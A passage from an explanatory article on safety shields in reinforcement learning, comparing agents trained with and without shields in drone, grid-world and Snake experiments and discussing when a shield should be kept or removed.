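The agent with the highest return with a shield lost 85 per cent of that return when the shield was removed. Its return fell to 31.2 out of 250, which is what a drone would earn by flying about a metre away from its target for the whole flight. With a penalty ten times as large, the return with the shield was only 3.4 points lower, and removing the shield made no difference on average. However, the results without the shield had a large standard deviation of 50 points.

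All the agents violated the constraints when they flew without the shield, even when their returns were good, although larger penalties led to fewer violations. The agent with a penalty of 10 still needed its shield, though someone who looked only at the returns might conclude otherwise.

### Adding a shield to a trained agent

An agent that trained freely has the opposite problem, because its values are based on being able to take actions that the shield now blocks. In the ravine example, suppose the agent loses 10 points if it falls and can also wait at the edge. With a discount factor of 0.95, it has learned that jumping is worth 8 and the safe path 6.30. Waiting for one step is worth $0.95 \times 8 = 7.6$, because the agent expects to jump afterwards. If the designer now adds a mask that blocks the jump, the agent waits, because waiting has the highest value of the remaining actions.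 It makes the same choice at every step, so it waits forever.

More training would solve this. If the agent kept learning with the mask in its updates and a learning rate of 1, the value of waiting would fall by 5 per cent with each wait. After four waits it would be 6.19, and the agent would take the path.

With continuous actions, the agent may instead keep pushing against the shield, causing back-and-forth movement that control engineers call chattering. In the simulated drone experiment, the agent trained without a shield or penalty lost 22 points when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues added the shield, and its commands changed about twice as abruptly as those of the best shielded agent. The best shielded agent earned 214.1 and also had to stay inside the permitted area. This suggests that having to stay inside the area accounts for about 8 of the 22 points, and the other agent's unfamiliarity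 with the shield accounts for the remaining 14.

An agent trained without a shield but with a suitable penalty for violations flew more smoothly in simulation than the best shielded agent. The same was true on the real drone, where abruptness was 143.8 for an agent with a violation penalty, 199.9 for the best shielded agent and 237.3 for the agent with neither. An agent that has learned to stay away from the limits rarely triggers the shield, even if it trained without one.

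#### Planning around the shield

If there is no time to retrain the agent, it can do some extra learning in a model of its environment. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, start with an agent trained by Dyna-Q, a version of Q-learning that also learns such a model and practises in it. After training, the agent checks before each move whether its preferred actions are safe for the next $N$ steps. If they aren't, the program copies the relevant part of the value table and simulates moves in the model, with the shield replacing the unsafe ones. It uses the results to update the copy, not the original table, and to choose an action, which the shield checks again.

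When the shield blocks an action and substitutes another, these updates credit the blocked action with the substitute's result. The agent therefore learns how to act with the shield in place, which would not prepare it for the shield's removal.

In one test in a small grid world, new obstacles blocked the route the agent had learned. A plain shield that replaced unsafe moves with stopping left the agent stuck in front of the obstacles. With one step of lookahead, the agent got around them on routes that were on average about 6 per cent longer than the shortest possible. Two steps reduced the excess to about 5 per cent, but each move took roughly 50 per cent more computing time.

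In a second test, a gate on the learned route stayed closed for the first few steps. Here the plain shield did best, because the agent stopped at the gate and walked through when it opened. Jin and colleagues note that this was luck. If the gate had stayed closed longer, a detour would have been faster, but the agent would have kept waiting.

Adding a shield after training can also improve performance. In the Snake experiment, it raised the reward of the agent trained without a shield from 78.1 to 96.0, slightly above that of the agent trained with an ordinary shield. A snake can't stand still, and the shield lets it choose among the remaining safe turns, so a blocked turn usually just sends it down another corridor.

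### Deciding whether to keep the shield

Keeping the shield is the best default where a failure would be serious. None of the methods above made an agent reliably safe without a shield, and neither does unshielded training. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* notes that an agent may violate safety after training simply because it continues to explore. If the shield will stay in place after training, the agent should usually train with it too, as Oh and colleagues recommend, so that it learns to plan around the blocked actions.

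The main drawbacks of keeping a shield are the computation and information it needs. The shield in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* has to cover every combination of states that an unreliable camera might report, so its size grows exponentially with the number of possible readings. Computing the shield only for situations that arise can help. In the game Snake, Könighofer and colleagues calculated the risks of the next turn while the snake was moving along a corridor. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps. The method suits robots that have time between decisions or can safely wait for the calculation.

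Fading out the shield makes more sense when it is too conservative and an occasional violation is acceptable, the case Carr and colleagues have in mind. It also makes sense in a simulator, where the shield can speed up early learning and the agent's remaining accidents do no damage. But the failure rate after the gradual removal, 0.1 per cent per episode, would still mean one failure every ten days for a robot that performs 100 tasks a day.

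Teaching the agent about blocked actions is useful even if the shield stays, because the shield's model may be wrong or its sensors may fail. An agent that rarely proposes unsafe actions is then less likely to cause an accident. The loss of reward can be small. Training with the strict informed shield led to the highest reward when the Snake agents played with a shield, and in the drone experiment, raising the correction penalty from 1 to 10 lowered the shielded return by less than 2 per cent.

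A designer who wants to remove the shield completely needs evidence about the agent's failures without it, because the agent's reward can hide them. The designer needs about 3,000 test episodes without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the agent fails in fewer than one episode in 1,000. For some networks, a mathematical proof of safety could replace these tests. Carr and colleagues point out that this kind of analysis may be simpler once the agent acts alone, because the analysis no longer has to include the shield.
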